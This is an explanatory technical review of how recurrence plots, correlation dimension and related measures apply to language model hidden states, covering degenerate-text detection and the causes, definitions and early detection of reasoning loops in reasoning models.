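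Averaging a window of vectors differs from delay embedding because an average ignores order. In the repeating sequence 1, 2, 3, 2, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) both have an average of 1.5, but the first leads to 3 and the second to 2. The pairs (2, 3) and (3, 2) also share an average and lead to different values. Averaging therefore makes every point ambiguous, whereas only the 2s were ambiguous in the original sequence.

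Duthé and colleagues found a case in which averaging still worked. When they gave their transformer no information about the order of the five past positions, its attention weighted them almost equally, but its internal path still formed the closed cycle expected of the oscillator. One likely reason is that the transformer adds the newest value to the average. In the number sequence, an average of 1.5 and a newest value of 2 can only come from the pair (1, 2). An analyst who wants smoother distances could likewise keep the newest hidden state alongside the window average.

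### Does stacking help with language models?

The evidence so far seems contradictory. Du and Tanaka-Ishii stacked three or five successive vectors of next-token log-probabilities and counted how many pairs lay within each distance. Stacking increased the distances, but at small distances the number of pairs still grew with distance at almost the same rate. This rate is the correlation dimension, so they conclude that single vectors are enough to estimate it. They also warn that delay embedding often works poorly for noisy systems with many dimensions, because noise builds up in the stacked vectors.

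Jaca and colleagues, by contrast, found single hidden states too noisy, and averaged the vectors in 16-token windows instead of stacking them. Their result shows that smoothing helps, but not that the order of past states supplies missing information.

Another difference is that Jaca and colleagues needed reliable distances between particular pairs of states, while Du and Tanaka-Ishii needed only the rate at which close pairs accumulate. That rate can be correct even if many of the close pairs are false. For example, if a point moves round a circle and an observer records only its horizontal position, the recorded values fill a line segment, which has dimension 1. Stacking two successive values unfolds the segment into a closed loop, which also has dimension 1. Yet before stacking, about half of the close pairs were false, because they joined moments when the point was moving in opposite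 directions. A stable correlation dimension is therefore no evidence that a recurrence plot of single vectors is free of false returns.

In *DMDIntel*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) fine-tuned three language models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters to classify short texts, then analysed the models' internal vectors to identify the words that mattered most for each classification. Their method looks for a matrix A such that h_{t+1} ≈ A h_t, breaks A down into a few characteristic patterns, and ranks words by how strongly they change the vector along those patterns. An extended version applies the same procedure to stacks of successive vectors.

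Joshi and colleagues compared the rankings with lists of important words from GPT-4.1. For product reviews, the stacked version worked best with all three models. They suggest this is because people often express sentiment in phrases of several words. For hate speech and fake news, where single words often decide the label, the unstacked version worked best. They describe the hidden states in the hate-speech data as "near-Markovian", meaning that each state depends mainly on the one before.

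That interpretation goes further than the test supports. The texts had at most 100 tokens, while the vectors had thousands of coordinates. With so many fewer steps than coordinates, some matrix A can reproduce almost any sequence of vectors exactly, even one that depends on the distant past. The rankings compare how well each version finds important words, which is only indirect evidence of how much history the model uses. The models were also reading text, not generating it.

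### A test that nobody seems to have run

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the false nearest neighbours algorithm to a language model's hidden states. The closest precedent is Gilpin (2020), *Deep reconstruction of strange attractors from time series*, which turned the count of false neighbours into a training penalty for networks that reconstruct a system from partial measurements. Gilpin notes that the penalty could apply to the hidden layers of any network.

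In principle, an analyst can adapt the algorithm to hidden states by replacing the difference between the next two numbers with the distance between the next two hidden states, and by skipping neighbours that are only a few tokens away in the same trace. Pooling many traces from the same model would make close neighbours easier to find.

Different next tokens would separate two neighbours even if their hidden states contained all the relevant history. To prevent this, the analyst finds two moments with nearly identical hidden states at the chosen layer, appends the same token to both contexts, and compares the hidden states that follow. If they differ sharply, the original states were missing something that the contexts contained. The analyst then repeats the test with pairs whose last two, four or eight hidden states all match. If the differences become small once the last k states match,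 k is a reasonable number of hidden states to stack in a recurrence plot for that model and layer. If they stay large, a short history is not enough, and some of the returns in such a plot will be false.

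## Correlation dimension and degenerate text

A recurrence plot shows which pairs of states are closer together than a single distance threshold. Correlation dimension measures how quickly such pairs become more common as the threshold rises. Grassberger and Procaccia introduced it in 1983 to describe chaotic systems. In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii use it to detect degenerate text, which is repetitive, incoherent or bland.

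### From recurrence rate to dimension

For a trajectory of N states, the correlation integral is

C(ε) = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} R(i,j)

where R is the recurrence matrix at threshold ε. This is the recurrence rate, written as a function of the threshold. If C(ε) is proportional to ε^d over some range of thresholds, a plot of ln C against ln ε is a straight line in that range. Its slope d is the correlation dimension, and any two thresholds in the range give it:

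d = (ln C(ε₂) − ln C(ε₁)) / (ln ε₂ − ln ε₁)

Points spaced one unit apart on a long line each have 20 others within a distance of 10 and 40 within a distance of 20. Doubling the threshold doubles the count, so the correlation dimension is d = ln 2 / ln 2 = 1. On a large square grid with the same spacing, the counts are 316 and 1,256, which gives d = ln(1,256/316) / ln 2, or 1.99. With a dimension of 6.5, doubling the threshold would multiply the recurrence rate by about 90.

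Multiplying all distances by the same number shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope, so the uniform shrinkage that a large shared component causes does not change the correlation dimension. Reordering the states does not change it either, so it measures how states cluster but, unlike determinism (DET), not whether the trajectory retraces a route.

The order does matter if the analyst uses a Theiler window, which leaves out pairs of states that are close in time. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) explains that the remaining pairs behave more like independent samples. A random walk shows why the window is needed. In a space with many dimensions, the walk moves a distance of about √n in n steps, so the states within ε of a given state are mostly those fewer than about ε² steps away. Their number grows as ε², which gives a dimension of 2 even though the walk never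 returns. Du and Tanaka-Ishii's formula includes all pairs.

### What ordinary text scores

Du and Tanaka-Ishii represent each position in a text by the model's next-token log-probabilities:

x_t(w) = ln P(next token is w, given the preceding tokens)

This vector has one number for each token in the vocabulary, typically about 100,000. The model computes it from the last layer's hidden state, so identical hidden states give identical vectors, but the distances between vectors can differ from the distances between the hidden states. Logarithms give unlikely tokens a lot of influence. A rise in probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred million moves the vector as far as a rise from 1% to 10%, although the first rise hardly affects the generated text.

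The main data set was the 60 longest articles in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Models read the first 20,000 tokens of each article, with the preceding 512 tokens as context. For better language models, the average correlation dimension settled around 6.5.

| Text | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|
| Words in random order | usually above 10 |
| Encyclopedia articles | about 6.5 on average |
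| C, Java and Python code | about 5 |
| Short patterns repeated many times | 1.83 on average |

Individual articles varied widely around the average, from 3.11 to 9.31 with Qwen2.5-7B. Of the 60 articles, the one on the prisoner's dilemma scored lowest with this model and with two others. A low value is therefore not enough to identify a faulty text.

The dimension adds information beyond perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The correlation between the two was −0.01 across the 60 articles. The dimension also seems to depend less on exact repetition than word counts do. Du and Tanaka-Ishii converted ten Japanese novels from the usual mixed script to a purely phonetic one with far fewer distinct characters. The share of repeated two-token sequences rose from 0.60 to 0.78, while the average dimension rose only from 6.44 to 6.57.

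The score of 1.83 comes from 12 patterns such as "012", repeated many times. If the model's predictions repeated exactly, there would be only a few distinct states, and the slope of C(ε) would be zero below the smallest distance between them. The measured value must therefore reflect small changes in the predictions as the context grows. Du and Tanaka-Ishii compare these changes to a random walk, which would explain a value near 2. For these texts, they left out distances below 10, where numerical errors would dominate the curve.

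### Context length and training stages

The correlation dimension depends on the model as well as the text. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii limited models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to one preceding token, the encyclopedia articles had a dimension of about 3. It rose to about 8 with 32 tokens of context, then fell to about 6.5 with longer contexts. They suggest that a little context lets the model distinguish more situations, while a longer context lets it identify irrelevant differences. Comparisons between texts therefore need the same model and context length.

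A similar pattern appeared during training, in three stages. The dimension first dropped rapidly as the model learned which tokens tend to follow which, then rose as it learned longer-range dependencies, and finally declined slowly. Perplexity fell throughout, so it did not distinguish these stages. Only the Pythia models had checkpoints early enough to show all three stages, and the other models showed only the last.

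In the two smallest Pythia models, with 14 and 160 million parameters, the dimension jumped to about 8 near the end of training, as the models became worse at repeating a sequence of symbols from their context. The measure may therefore be useful for monitoring training, though evidence from two related models is limited.

### Repetitive, incoherent and bland answers

In a controlled test, Du and Tanaka-Ishii asked GPT-4o for normal, deliberately bland and deliberately disjointed answers to 20 generic prompts, such as one about the importance of realistic goals. They made repetitive texts by repeating the first sentence of a normal answer until it reached about the same length. They then ran all the texts through Falcon3-10B, an open model.

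| Text | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

All three kinds of degenerate text had a significantly lower correlation dimension than normal answers. The p-value for repetitive text, 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, equals 1/2²⁰, the smallest that a one-sided test of this kind can give with 20 prompts, so repetitive text apparently had a lower dimension on every prompt. Perplexity fell for repetitive and bland text but rose for incoherent text.

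These texts differ from the failures that models produce on their own. The instructions for normal answers called for vivid detail, named objects and original comparisons, so the gap between normal and bland answers may partly reflect the difference between ornate and plain writing. A clear, useful answer in plain language might also score low. The encyclopedia articles averaged 6.56 with Falcon3-10B, and even the normal answers scored well below that.

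The result for incoherent text is difficult to reconcile with the result for shuffled words. Both kinds of text lack a coherent argument, yet incoherent text scores below 4 and shuffled words score above 10. Shuffling also destroys the grammar, while the incoherent passages still consist of fluent sentences, but this difference does not explain why the passages score below normal text. If the model made no use of earlier sentences, the value would probably be nearer to 8, as with a 32-token context. Du and Tanaka-Ishii suggest in their introduction that plausible but irrelevant text could have a high dimension.

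Disorder can therefore raise or lower the correlation dimension. An experiment could find where the effect reverses by shuffling the same normal answers in progressively smaller pieces, from whole sentences to blocks of ten words to single words. Combining the dimension with perplexity might also help distinguish repetitive text from incoherent text, since both had a low dimension but perplexity was low in repetitive text and high in incoherent text.

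### Random names and invented names

In another test, models continued a comma-separated list of random English first names to about 1,024 tokens. The correlation dimension should drop suddenly if a model starts repeating itself or loses track of the list. With 512 tokens of input, the dimension averaged 3.54 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 8.89 for Yi1.5-34B.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii compared these averages with the models' scores on HelloEval, a test of long text completion, and found a rank correlation of 0.952 across eight models. However, the two largest models came top on both measures, and without them the correlation would be 0.886. A high dimension is also desirable in this task because a good continuation of a random list should itself be random, whereas the same unpredictability could be a fault in an argument.

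In the last test, seven models read an article on process theism, a school of theology, and then had to continue its long list of little-known scholars. Du and Tanaka-Ishii report that the five models with a correlation dimension below 5 invented names, while the two above 5 recalled real ones. They suggest that recall draws on long-range dependencies and that invention only imitates the format of a list.

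The printed examples show a less clear division. Qwen2.5-32B, with a dimension of 4.42, counted as inventing names, but two of its nine names were on the real list. Falcon3-7B, with a dimension of 6.68, counted as recalling names, with three of its seven on the list. A name missing from the list may still be real. For example, Qwen2.5-32B named Charles Hartshorne, a philosopher mentioned in the prompt. Both models counted as recalling names come from the Falcon3 family, so that family's training data could explain both their recall and their high dimension. The prisoner's dilemma article also had a dimension below 5 with all three models in the detailed comparison, but there was no reported link to invention.

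### Following the dimension during generation

The tests so far give each finished text a single score. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, recomputed the dimension after every generated token. This takes little computation because each new state adds only its distances to the earlier states. In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, continued an article on Heidegger from its first 1,000 tokens.

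At lower temperatures, exact loops became more common and the average dimension fell. The dimension also fell in an experiment where exact loops were less common, in which the program kept adjusting the temperature to hold next-token entropy at 2.0 nats, a relatively high level. The text could still degenerate in subtler ways, such as repeating a template with one word changed each time, and a search for exact repeats would miss much of this.

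The scores are not comparable with those from 2025, which came from fitting the slope over distances of about 100 to 500. Du and Tanaka-Ishii found that range too sensitive to small changes in the trajectory and used 500 to 1,200 instead. They counted a text as collapsed if its dimension fell to 8 or below. An ordinary encyclopedia article, at 6.5 on the old scale, would count as collapsed under that rule. Analysts therefore have to base any alarm threshold on their own measurements of normal texts, made with the same model and distance range.

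The study also tried to prevent collapse by weakening the most persistent directions in the vectors that the model stores for attention. At a temperature of 0.7, this raised the share of texts whose correlation dimension stayed above 8 from 8% to 56%. The study used the dimension to define success, so the result depends on how well the dimension measures collapse. Other language models rated the writing quality of only the texts above the cut-off, so the ratings cannot show that texts below it were worse.

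### How many tokens an estimate needs

A short trace cannot support a high dimension, because it has too few close pairs. Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, derived a limit from this. Let E be the largest distance between any two states, and suppose that the power law holds from E down to a smaller distance ρE. The N states form about N²/2 pairs, of which about (N²/2)ρ^d are closer than ρE. At least one such pair must exist to give any information at that distance. Ignoring the factor of 2, this requires

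d ≤ 2 ln N / ln(1/ρ).

*Estimating fractal dimensions* (Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues, 2021), a review comparing methods for estimating dimension, uses ρ = 0.1 as an example. It also discusses a stricter rule from Tsonis and colleagues, which requires 10^(2+0.4d) points. The table shows both applied to reasoning traces.

| Trace length | Limit with ρ = 0.1 | Limit with ρ = 0.2 | Limit under the stricter rule |
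|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 6.0 | 8.6 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 tokens | 8.0 | 11.4 | 5.0 |
| 32,000 tokens | 9.0 | 12.9 | 6.3 |

Measuring a dimension of 6.5 requires about 1,800 tokens under Eckmann and Ruelle's limit with ρ = 0.1, and about 40,000 under the stricter rule. A formula that *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* calls pessimistic gives about 3 million, even without its extra factor for delay embedding. These estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but a trace of 1,000 tokens is too short by all of them.

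A simulation by Datseris and colleagues supports the more lenient limit. They used a chaotic system with a dimension of about 6.9. With 500 points, the estimate was between 5.57 and 5.94, which is too low and a deceptively narrow range. With 10,000 points, it was between 5.51 and 7.46. A similar problem arose in climate research, where some studies wrongly claimed a dimension of about 3 for the whole climate system.

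Estimates can also exceed the limit if the distances do not follow a power law. For example, the distances between 1,000 random vectors with 1,536 independent coordinates bunch around 55.4. Roughly 0.135% of pairs are closer than 52.4 and 0.0032% are closer than 51.4, so the slope between those two thresholds is about 195. This slope reflects how tightly the distances bunch together, not the true dimension of 1,536 or any self-similarity. In the random-names test, the four best models scored between 6.45 and 8.89, which is above the limit for ρ = 0.1 of 5.4 for 512 tokens and 6.0 for 1,024. Those scores may still be useful for ranking models, but they are doubtful as estimates of dimension.

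The fitted range can also be very short. By default, Du and Tanaka-Ishii fit the slope between C = 20/(N(N − 1)) and C = 1/N. For a trace of 1,000 tokens, this runs from 10 close pairs to about 500, or recurrence rates of 0.002% to 0.1%. The recurrence plots in earlier sections used rates of 3% to 10%, so they counted much more distant states as recurrences. If the dimension is 6.5, the distance less than doubles while the number of pairs grows fiftyfold, and many curves look straight over so short a range.

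Ten pairs are also a small sample. If random variation changes that count by √10, or about a third, the slope between the two ends of the range changes by about 8%. For a dimension of 6.5, that is 0.5, almost as large as the 0.53 difference between normal and bland answers. Averaging over 20 prompts can make such a difference reliable, but a single answer could easily be misclassified. Tan and colleagues point out that the error reported by a line-fitting program is not a confidence interval for the dimension. Each count includes all the pairs from smaller thresholds, so the points on the curve are not independent.

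### Last-layer hidden states and sampling

Jaca and colleagues applied the same method directly to hidden states, as part of their argument that language models are chaotic. They compared the first and last layers of their 1.5-billion-parameter model with random vectors. The first layer closely resembled the random vectors, apart from repeated tokens. Those repeats have a distance of zero, so the curve is flat at small thresholds. It then rises steeply where the distances between different tokens bunch together, and neither part gives a useful dimension.

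In the last layer, greedy decoding produced a curve with a more gradual, nearly straight section, which Jaca and colleagues interpret as low-dimensional deterministic chaos. They caution that the slope of this section depends on how distance is measured and is not a precise dimension. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 broke up the straight section but hardly changed the first layer's curve. They conclude that the chaotic dynamics arise mainly in the deeper layers and that random token choices suppress them.

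Du and Tanaka-Ishii's results weaken this conclusion. They found nearly straight curves when models processed human-written encyclopedia articles, so such a curve does not require deterministic decoding. The two studies used different vectors, but stacking several log-probability vectors, which brings in more of the context, barely changed the slope. Greedy decoding also tends to produce more repetition than sampling, and repetition lowers the dimension, so repeated passages rather than chaos could explain the difference between the two decoding methods.

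Points that don't form a trajectory can also have a low dimension. Jaca and colleagues measured the model's table of about 150,000 token embeddings, which has no order in time, and found a dimension far below that of random vectors. A useful control would be to run human-written text through the same model and plot the curve for its last layer. If the straight section also appeared there, it would reflect how the model represents text, regardless of how the tokens were chosen.

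### Other estimates of dimension

Several other numbers also go by the name of dimension, and they can disagree about the same trajectory. Some depend on how the variance spreads over the whole set of states. If λ_k is the variance along the k-th principal component, the participation ratio is

PR = (Σ_k λ_k)² / Σ_k λ_k².

It equals n if n directions have equal variance and the rest have none. A related measure, PCA90, is the number of principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance.

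Nearest-neighbour estimates use only small distances. In the TwoNN method, r₁ and r₂ are the distances from a state to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and the estimated dimension is 1 divided by the average of ln(r₂/r₁). An average of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and 0.1 gives 10. The average is smaller in higher dimensions because the number of neighbours grows faster with distance, so the second neighbour tends to be only slightly farther away than the first.

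For points scattered at random around a circle, correlation dimension and TwoNN both give about 1, because the points lie on a curve. The participation ratio and PCA90 both give 2, because the circle extends in two directions. The gap can be much larger for a smooth path that turns through 100 perpendicular directions in succession. The path is still one-dimensional, but its PCA90 could be about 90.

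Dominant coordinates affect the participation ratio especially strongly. In the layers where two directions hold at least 98% of the variance, the ratio cannot exceed about 2.1, no matter how the states vary in the other directions. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) found that the participation ratio behaved inconsistently across language models. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 5 to 38 for hidden states with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. These estimates describe how states differ across many inputs, so they are not directly comparable with the dimension of one reasoning trace.

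Gjølbye and colleagues' length correction removed most of the link between difficulty and PCA90, and it had a similar effect on TwoNN. Before the correction, even the direction of the apparent link between difficulty and dimension depended on the estimator. For reasoning models in programming, harder problems had a higher PCA90 but a lower TwoNN dimension. The median correlation between difficulty and TwoNN dimension was −0.41 before the correction and +0.03 after it.

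## Detecting reasoning loops

A model in a reasoning loop writes the same passage repeatedly, often until it reaches its token limit without giving an answer. A loop is a recurrence by definition, so recurrence measures should respond to it. But a simple search for repeated text also finds most loops, so measuring hidden states is worth the extra work only if it detects loops earlier or finds ones that a text search misses.

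### Why reasoning models loop

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. A response counted as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times.

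Every model looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose. Within a family, smaller models looped more. Under greedy decoding, the looping rate was 76% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 49% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Most models also looped more on harder problems. The exceptions were two Phi-4 models, which often reached the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to write it down.

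Pipis and colleagues attribute these loops to errors in learning. Greedy decoding with a limited context must eventually repeat itself, but the loops appeared within 30,000 tokens, far too soon for that to be the cause. Part of their evidence comes from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned to reason from the output of a larger model, QwQ-32B. The student looped in 30% of its greedy responses, compared with 4% for the teacher. A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop about as often as the teacher.

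To show how such errors cause loops, they trained small transformers on an artificial maze. A start point leads to a junction with five paths, and the goal is at the end of one. In the training examples, a walker moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and goes back to the start with probability 0.3.

The right path at the junction is hard to learn. A model that cannot tell the five paths apart divides the 0.7 probability of going forward equally among them, giving each 0.14. Going back to the start is easy to learn and keeps its probability of 0.3, so greedy decoding goes back every time it reaches the junction. In general, if going back has probability p in the training data and the model cannot tell n ways forward apart, each way forward gets (1 − p)/n, and greedy decoding goes back whenever p is larger than that. The trained network reached the goal in only 5.5% of greedy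 attempts, although picking a path at random would succeed 20% of the time.

Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion and found signs of it in a real trace. While working on a problem about sorting letters into pairs, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how a pair becomes a two-letter word. They cut the trace just before the final loop and had the student and the teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's.

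The other error appears even when no part of the task is hard to learn. In a second version of the maze, the walker picks one of the five paths at random and returns to the start if it is wrong. Each path should have a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and it tended to favour the same paths each time it returned to the junction. Its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding turns this slight preference into a fixed choice, so the model kept trying the same wrong path. It reached the goal in 44% of attempts with greedy decoding and about 99% with sampling.

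Sampling at a temperature of 1 corrects this second error well, producing walks about as long as those of a perfect learner. Sampling works less well for risk aversion, because the model still gives too little probability to the right path. In a version of the first maze with some exploration, walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Similarly, real student models mostly stopped looping at high temperatures but still wrote longer responses than their teacher. Any detector that looks for repetition can therefore miss a learning error when the temperature is higher.

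Once a loop starts, it also tends to strengthen itself. In real traces, the model became more confident in the next repetition as the loop went on. In the maze, adding loops to 0.1% of the training examples was enough to produce this effect. A warning is therefore most useful early, while the model still gives other continuations a reasonable probability.

### What counts as a loop

Published loop rates depend heavily on how a loop is defined. When Pipis and colleagues loosened their rule from 20 repeats of a 30-item run to 10 repeats of a 10-item run, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. They inspected the responses that met only the looser rule and found that nearly all the repetition was harmless, such as reusing a formula.

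Other definitions do not require identical wording. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts a trace as looping if the model repeatedly resumes from a point that it has already found to be wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looped in 83% of its failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems under greedy decoding and in 48% with sampling. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes any response with more than 20 self-correction phrases. By this definition, 26.5% of the responses from one of its models looped, but 42.5% of the looping responses were correct, so the definition evidently includes some useful checking.

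Models from 2026 still loop, although new training methods can remove most verbatim loops. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one such method. The method has the model generate text at low temperatures, finds the first token of the first repeat, and trains the model to prefer other tokens that its predictions already made plausible at that point. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on six Arabic-centric models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, applies the same method. Both papers count a passage as a loop when it repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters.

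In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead edited a few internal components in Google's Gemma 4 models. The table shows loop rates before and after each treatment.

| Model | Prompts and temperature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3, average of six models | Mixed, mostly maths and code, 0.1 to 0.6 | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Reasoning-heavy, greedy | 22.9% | 1% |
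| LFM2.5-2.6B, early version | Hard maths and code | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 4, four models together | Long factual lists, 0.7 | 12.0% | 3.1% |

The average for the Jais models fell to 0.6% after further reinforcement learning. Liquid AI also found that its two treated models scored best with near-greedy decoding. Much of the apparent benefit of higher temperatures for reasoning may therefore come from avoiding loops.

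A more common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that the model has already used. This can damage text that needs repetition. With a strong penalty, one Gemma model began inventing commands in a computer program because it had already used the correct ones.

The Gemma study also describes loops that a search for identical text can miss. Asked to list the 88 constellations, one model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for all the rest. Because each line has a different number, the text detector has to strip the numbers before comparing lines. In a human check of 81 outputs, 88% of those the detector flagged were real loops, and it found 82% of all loops. With longer token limits, the two larger edited models kept correcting and rephrasing a fact they could not recall, without repeating themselves exactly. Hidden states could be most useful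 for detecting this kind of loop.

### LoopBench

*Circular Reasoning* introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to make models loop, with 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long calculations (square roots, long division and Newton's method), and the other four require keeping track of many conditions or steps (the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes).

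*Circular Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, the model repeats one or more digits for a total of more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, it repeats one or more sentences. The two kinds respond differently to temperature, as the results for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model show.

| Temperature | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.4% | 45.1% |
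| 0.6 | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.9% | 2.1% |

Statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, none of the responses from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, had statement loops, but 17.9% had numerical loops. This fits the maze experiments, since reasoning models learn from their training data to go back and start again.

The paper finds no clear link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The disagreement is smaller for statement loops, whose rate fell from 10.4% in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 4.3% in the 32-billion-parameter version. The rate of numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4% between the same two models.

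Some of the printed example problems are faulty. The 500-token limit is based on the assumption that no problem requires more than 500 digits, but one requires 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001. That root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros and could count as a numerical loop.

Another example asks for a path from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9) that changes one coordinate by 1 at each step. The path must avoid every point whose coordinates sum to a multiple of 3, except the start and goal. Each step changes the sum by 1, so every path must pass through a point with a sum of 3, and the problem has no solution. If many of the path problems are like this, some of the statement loops show how models handle impossible tasks, not how they fail at solvable ones.

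### Hidden states inside a loop

*Circular Reasoning* compares the hidden states of the same token in successive cycles of a loop, such as the "But" that opens a repeated paragraph. As the loop continued, the cosine similarity between one cycle and the next approached 1. The Euclidean distance also shrank almost to zero, which is stronger evidence that the states were converging, because even unrelated hidden states can have a high cosine similarity.

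With a fixed threshold, a recurrence plot of such a loop would show increasingly solid diagonals. If the threshold is instead adjusted so that 10% of state pairs count as recurrent, much of the change would appear in the threshold, so a detector should record the threshold as well as determinism (DET).

The paper attributes the persistence of loops to attention. The models attend mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so once the recent tokens are all repeats, another repeat becomes more likely.

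In *Circular Reasoning*, the researchers averaged the last-layer hidden states over each sentence of a looping trace, sorted the sentences into 200 clusters of similar states, and plotted each sentence's cluster number against its position in the trace. In their examples, the cluster numbers began to cycle well before the text repeated. Many sentences in these clusters expressed doubt or announced a fresh start, such as "Wait, let me think differently."

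This plot contains the same information as a coarse recurrence plot. If c_i is the cluster of sentence i, set

R(i,j) = 1 if c_i = c_j, and R(i,j) = 0 otherwise.

A repeating series of cluster numbers then appears as a set of diagonal lines in the plot. The number of clusters replaces the distance threshold, and fewer clusters produce more matches. With 200 clusters of equal size, about 0.5% of pairs match in a long trace. The plot is coarse because two nearby states in different clusters do not match, while two more distant states in the same cluster do.

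A made-up example shows how clusters can give an earlier warning than the wording.

| Position | Sentence | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try red for house two. | A |
| 2 | That breaks clue four. | B |
| 3 | Wait, start again. | C |
| 4 | Suppose house two is red. | A |
| 5 | Clue four rules this out. | B |
| 6 | Maybe I misread something. | C |
| 7 | Suppose house two is red. | A |
| 8 | Clue four rules this out. | B |
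| 9 | Maybe I misread something. | C |

In the cluster plot, the matches (1,4), (2,5) and (3,6) complete a diagonal of three points at sentence 6. In a plot based on identical wording, the first such diagonal is (4,7), (5,8) and (6,9), which is complete only at sentence 9.

The clusters could also cycle when a model repeats a useful routine. The paper's cluster plots all come from traces that ended in loops, so they cannot show how often a cycle of clusters leads to a solution. The clustering used the whole trace, including the loop, but a system that monitors a model during generation would have to form its clusters from earlier traces.

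### Predicting a loop with CUSUM

*Circular Reasoning* uses hidden states to predict statement loops, but its detector does not measure recurrence. It starts with a linear classifier trained to separate looping text from normal text. For each new sentence, the classifier takes the average last-layer hidden state h_i and computes a score:

x_i = w·h_i + b

A positive score means that the sentence resembles looping text. Single scores are noisy, so the detector adds them up with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

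S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r)

The reference value r is the average score on traces without loops. The detector raises an alarm when S_i stays above a limit H for several sentences in a row. For example, if x_i − r is 0.5, −1, 2, 2 and 2 for five successive sentences, S_i is 0.5, 0, 2, 4 and 6. If H is 3 and the rule requires two sentences in a row above it, the detector raises the alarm at the fifth sentence.

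The researchers tested the detector on eight models with greedy decoding, using at least 50 looping and 50 normal LoopBench traces for each. In 64% to 76% of looping traces, it raised an alarm before the text repeated, but it raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal traces. The successful warnings came on average 36 to 51 sentences, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, before the repetition.

For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the detector caught 76% of loops early and had a false-alarm rate of 28%. Dropping the requirement that S_i stay above the limit for several sentences raised these rates to 84% and 40%. The paper compares the detector only with this simpler version, so we do not know whether trace length or a count of words such as "wait" would predict loops equally well.

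The false-alarm rates are surprisingly high given how the paper sets the limit, H, which is at least 1.2 times the highest S_i in a set of normal traces. With 50 such traces, a new trace of the same kind would have only about a 1 in 51 chance (2%) of exceeding even the highest S_i. A rate of 28% suggests that the normal traces in the test differed from those used to set H, perhaps because they were longer or came from other tasks.

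Because r equals the average normal score, S_i does not tend to fall back during normal text, which could be a problem in longer traces. If successive scores are independent, S_i behaves like a random walk that cannot go below zero, and its typical height grows with the square root of the number of sentences. It would be about twice as high after 400 sentences as after 100, even if all the text were normal. The usual solution is to set r between the average normal score and the average score near a loop, so that S_i tends to return to zero in normal text.

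### How many alarms are right?

The test sets contained similar numbers of looping and normal traces, but loops are much rarer in most uses. If a share π of traces loop, the detector catches a share s of them early, and it raises false alarms in a share f of normal traces, then the share of alarms that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The table applies the 14-billion-parameter model's values, s = 0.76 and f = 0.28, to 10,000 traces at three loop rates.

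| Traces that loop | Loops caught early | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (0.6%) | 46 | 2,783 | 1.6% |
| 667 (6.67%) | 507 | 2,613 | 16% |
| 3,714 (37.14%) | 2,823 | 1,760 | 62% |

The highest rate is for the model's statement loops on LoopBench at a temperature of 0.6. The middle rate, 6.67%, is for the same model on AIME 2025 and represents only two of 30 problems, but the rate was similar (6.25%) on a sample of 200 graduate-level questions. The lowest is the average for the finished Jais models. It was measured with a different loop rule and is included only to show what happens when loops are rare. At that rate, false alarms would have to fall below 0.5% of normal traces for half of all alarms to be correct.

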